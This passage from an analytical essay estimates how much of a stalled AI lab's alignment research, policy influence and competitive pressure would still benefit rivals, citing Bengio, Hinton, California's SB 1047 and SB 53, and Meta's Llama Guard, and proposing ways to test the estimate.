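Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, have influenced policy without running a frontier lab. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. His warnings have reached a large audience but are harder to trace to particular rules.

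Support from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. Both backed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and he signed it. Two bills aren't enough to show that Anthropic's endorsement changed the outcome, particularly since SB 53 required much less of developers. Bengio and Hinton also draw on reputations from decades of scientific work, which most executives of a stalled lab would not have.

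### How much would survive

Much of a stalled lab's new research wouldn't need a frontier model, so rivals would probably keep most of the benefit of its research for the first year or two. They would keep less of the benefit of its policy work, because the lab would have less influence over new laws. They would keep very little of the benefit of competing with it.

Suppose, as a guess, that rivals keep 80% of the benefit from research, 60% from policy and 10% from competitive pressure. The table applies these figures to the earlier example of a careful lab and two rivals.

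| Where the spillover comes from | Share that survives | Original spillover at which a stall changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A third from each source | 50% | 31% |
| Two-thirds from competitive pressure, a sixth from each of the others | 30% | 25% |
| Two-thirds from research, a sixth from each of the others | 65% | 39% |

About half seems a reasonable central estimate for how much of the lab's alignment research and policy influence would survive during the first two years. If so, the stall would make the world more dangerous only if the lab had been cutting its rivals' hazard by at least almost a third. After two years, the surviving share would fall as frontier models developed problems that the lab could not study.

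Researchers could use Meta's stall to check part of this estimate. Meta published several safety tools before Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, including Llama Guard, which filters dangerous requests and answers. Researchers could count how often other developers reported using these tools before and after that date, then compare the result with the trend for similar tools from companies that had not stalled. To check policy influence, they could track which of a lab's proposed amendments became law before and after it fell behind.

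The automated researchers make a more direct experiment possible. Someone could remove one lab's papers from the literature survey, run the agents many times with and without those papers, and measure how much less of the safety gap the agents close without them. Fifty agent runs would cost only about $48,000, at about $960 each, excluding monitoring and GPUs. The experiment would measure how useful the papers were, but not whether a rival would use them.
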